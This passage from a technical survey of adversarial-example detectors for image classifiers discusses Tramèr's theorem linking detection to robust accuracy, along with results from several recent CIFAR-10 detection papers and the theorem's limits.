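Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make all the claims plausible. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers has an accuracy of 75.3% under attack at 8/255. Two of the detectors in the table implied classifiers with accuracies under attack of 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255. Both would still be more robust than the best classifier in *VanillaBench*, since a classifier that withstands larger changes also withstands smaller ones.

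### Recent detectors and attackers who know about them

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested a failure predictor, called a verifier, against attackers who know how it works. The verifier starts as a copy of the primary model and trains on images altered to fool both models. In use, the verifier rejects an image if it gives too low a probability to the primary model's answer. They set the cut-offs to reject about 5% of unaltered images.

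On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.79 and missed 57% of successful attacks. Simpler detectors that used the primary model's confidence or internal activations had AUROCs of 0.03 or less, because the attacks made altered images look more normal than unaltered ones. The verifier's advantage came almost entirely from its training on attacks. In one comparison, removing that training lowered its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.01.

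The verifier passes Tramèr's check easily. Subtracting the primary model's 7% error rate, the 6% false alarm rate and the 57% missed attack rate from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had already reached 79% at 4/255.

As with blur and fog, results on one type of perturbation did not always carry over to another. Two new attack methods with the same limit on the change to each pixel were no better at getting past the verifier than the one used in training. When the limit was instead on the overall distance between the original and altered images, about 95% of attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and 38% did on a third set of images, STL-10.

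Another approach, closer to the converse of Tramèr's theorem, is to make a detector from the primary model's own robustness. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, replaced the impossible search with a calculation. They use the margin, which is the gap between a model's scores for its first and second choices. If L limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes, then for any successful attack of overall size up to ε:

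margin of altered image + margin of original ≤ √2 · L · ε

An attacked image must therefore have a small margin, and a detector that rejects every image with a small margin will catch it. For most networks no useful value of L is known, so the researchers estimate it for each image, which weakens the guarantee. In their CIFAR-10 test at ε = 0.5, the guarantee covered 79% of the attacks, although one version of the detector caught all of them.

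That version also rejected 94% of unaltered images, mainly because the primary model had small margins on most of them. After the researchers trained the primary model on adversarial examples, the detector rejected 32% of unaltered images and still caught at least 99% of attacks. At ε = 0.1, it rejected 30% even without that training.

### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, a detector can be useful without being surprising. If the best classifier has a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255, a detector with 79% at 8/255 would be consistent with that result, and it would handle perturbations twice as large.

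*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that can reject inputs and also adjusts itself to the unlabelled test images before answering. Tramèr's theorem does not cover this adjustment. The system reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier the paper cites at that perturbation size. Because the system can reject inputs, a fairer comparison is with a classifier at 4/255, for which Tramèr's table lists 79%.

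The proof also requires a true measure of distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. It does not apply to adversarial patches, such as a sticker on a road sign, if their size is measured as the number of neighbouring pixels they cover. That measure violates the inequality because two small patches in opposite corners make a change that no single small patch could.

The theorem is not evidence against predicting failures under ordinary blur, noise or typos. Robust accuracy depends on the worst change within ε, whereas the tests in earlier sections and the multicalibration theorem average over many cases. Suppose that for every image, one in a million of the possible small changes fools both the primary model and its failure predictor. Random noise would almost never produce such a change, so the predictor could look nearly perfect in an ordinary test. But its robust accuracy would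 be zero, because an attacker needs to find only one such change for each image.

A detector built for attacks may be of little use under ordinary conditions. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how a change to an image grows as it passes through a network's layers. The change grew at some layer by more than a limit set from harmless alterations in 88% of attacked images, but in only 4% of harmlessly altered ones. A detector that relies on this difference could miss a primary model's failures on blurred photographs, because it is designed to treat ordinary alterations as normal.
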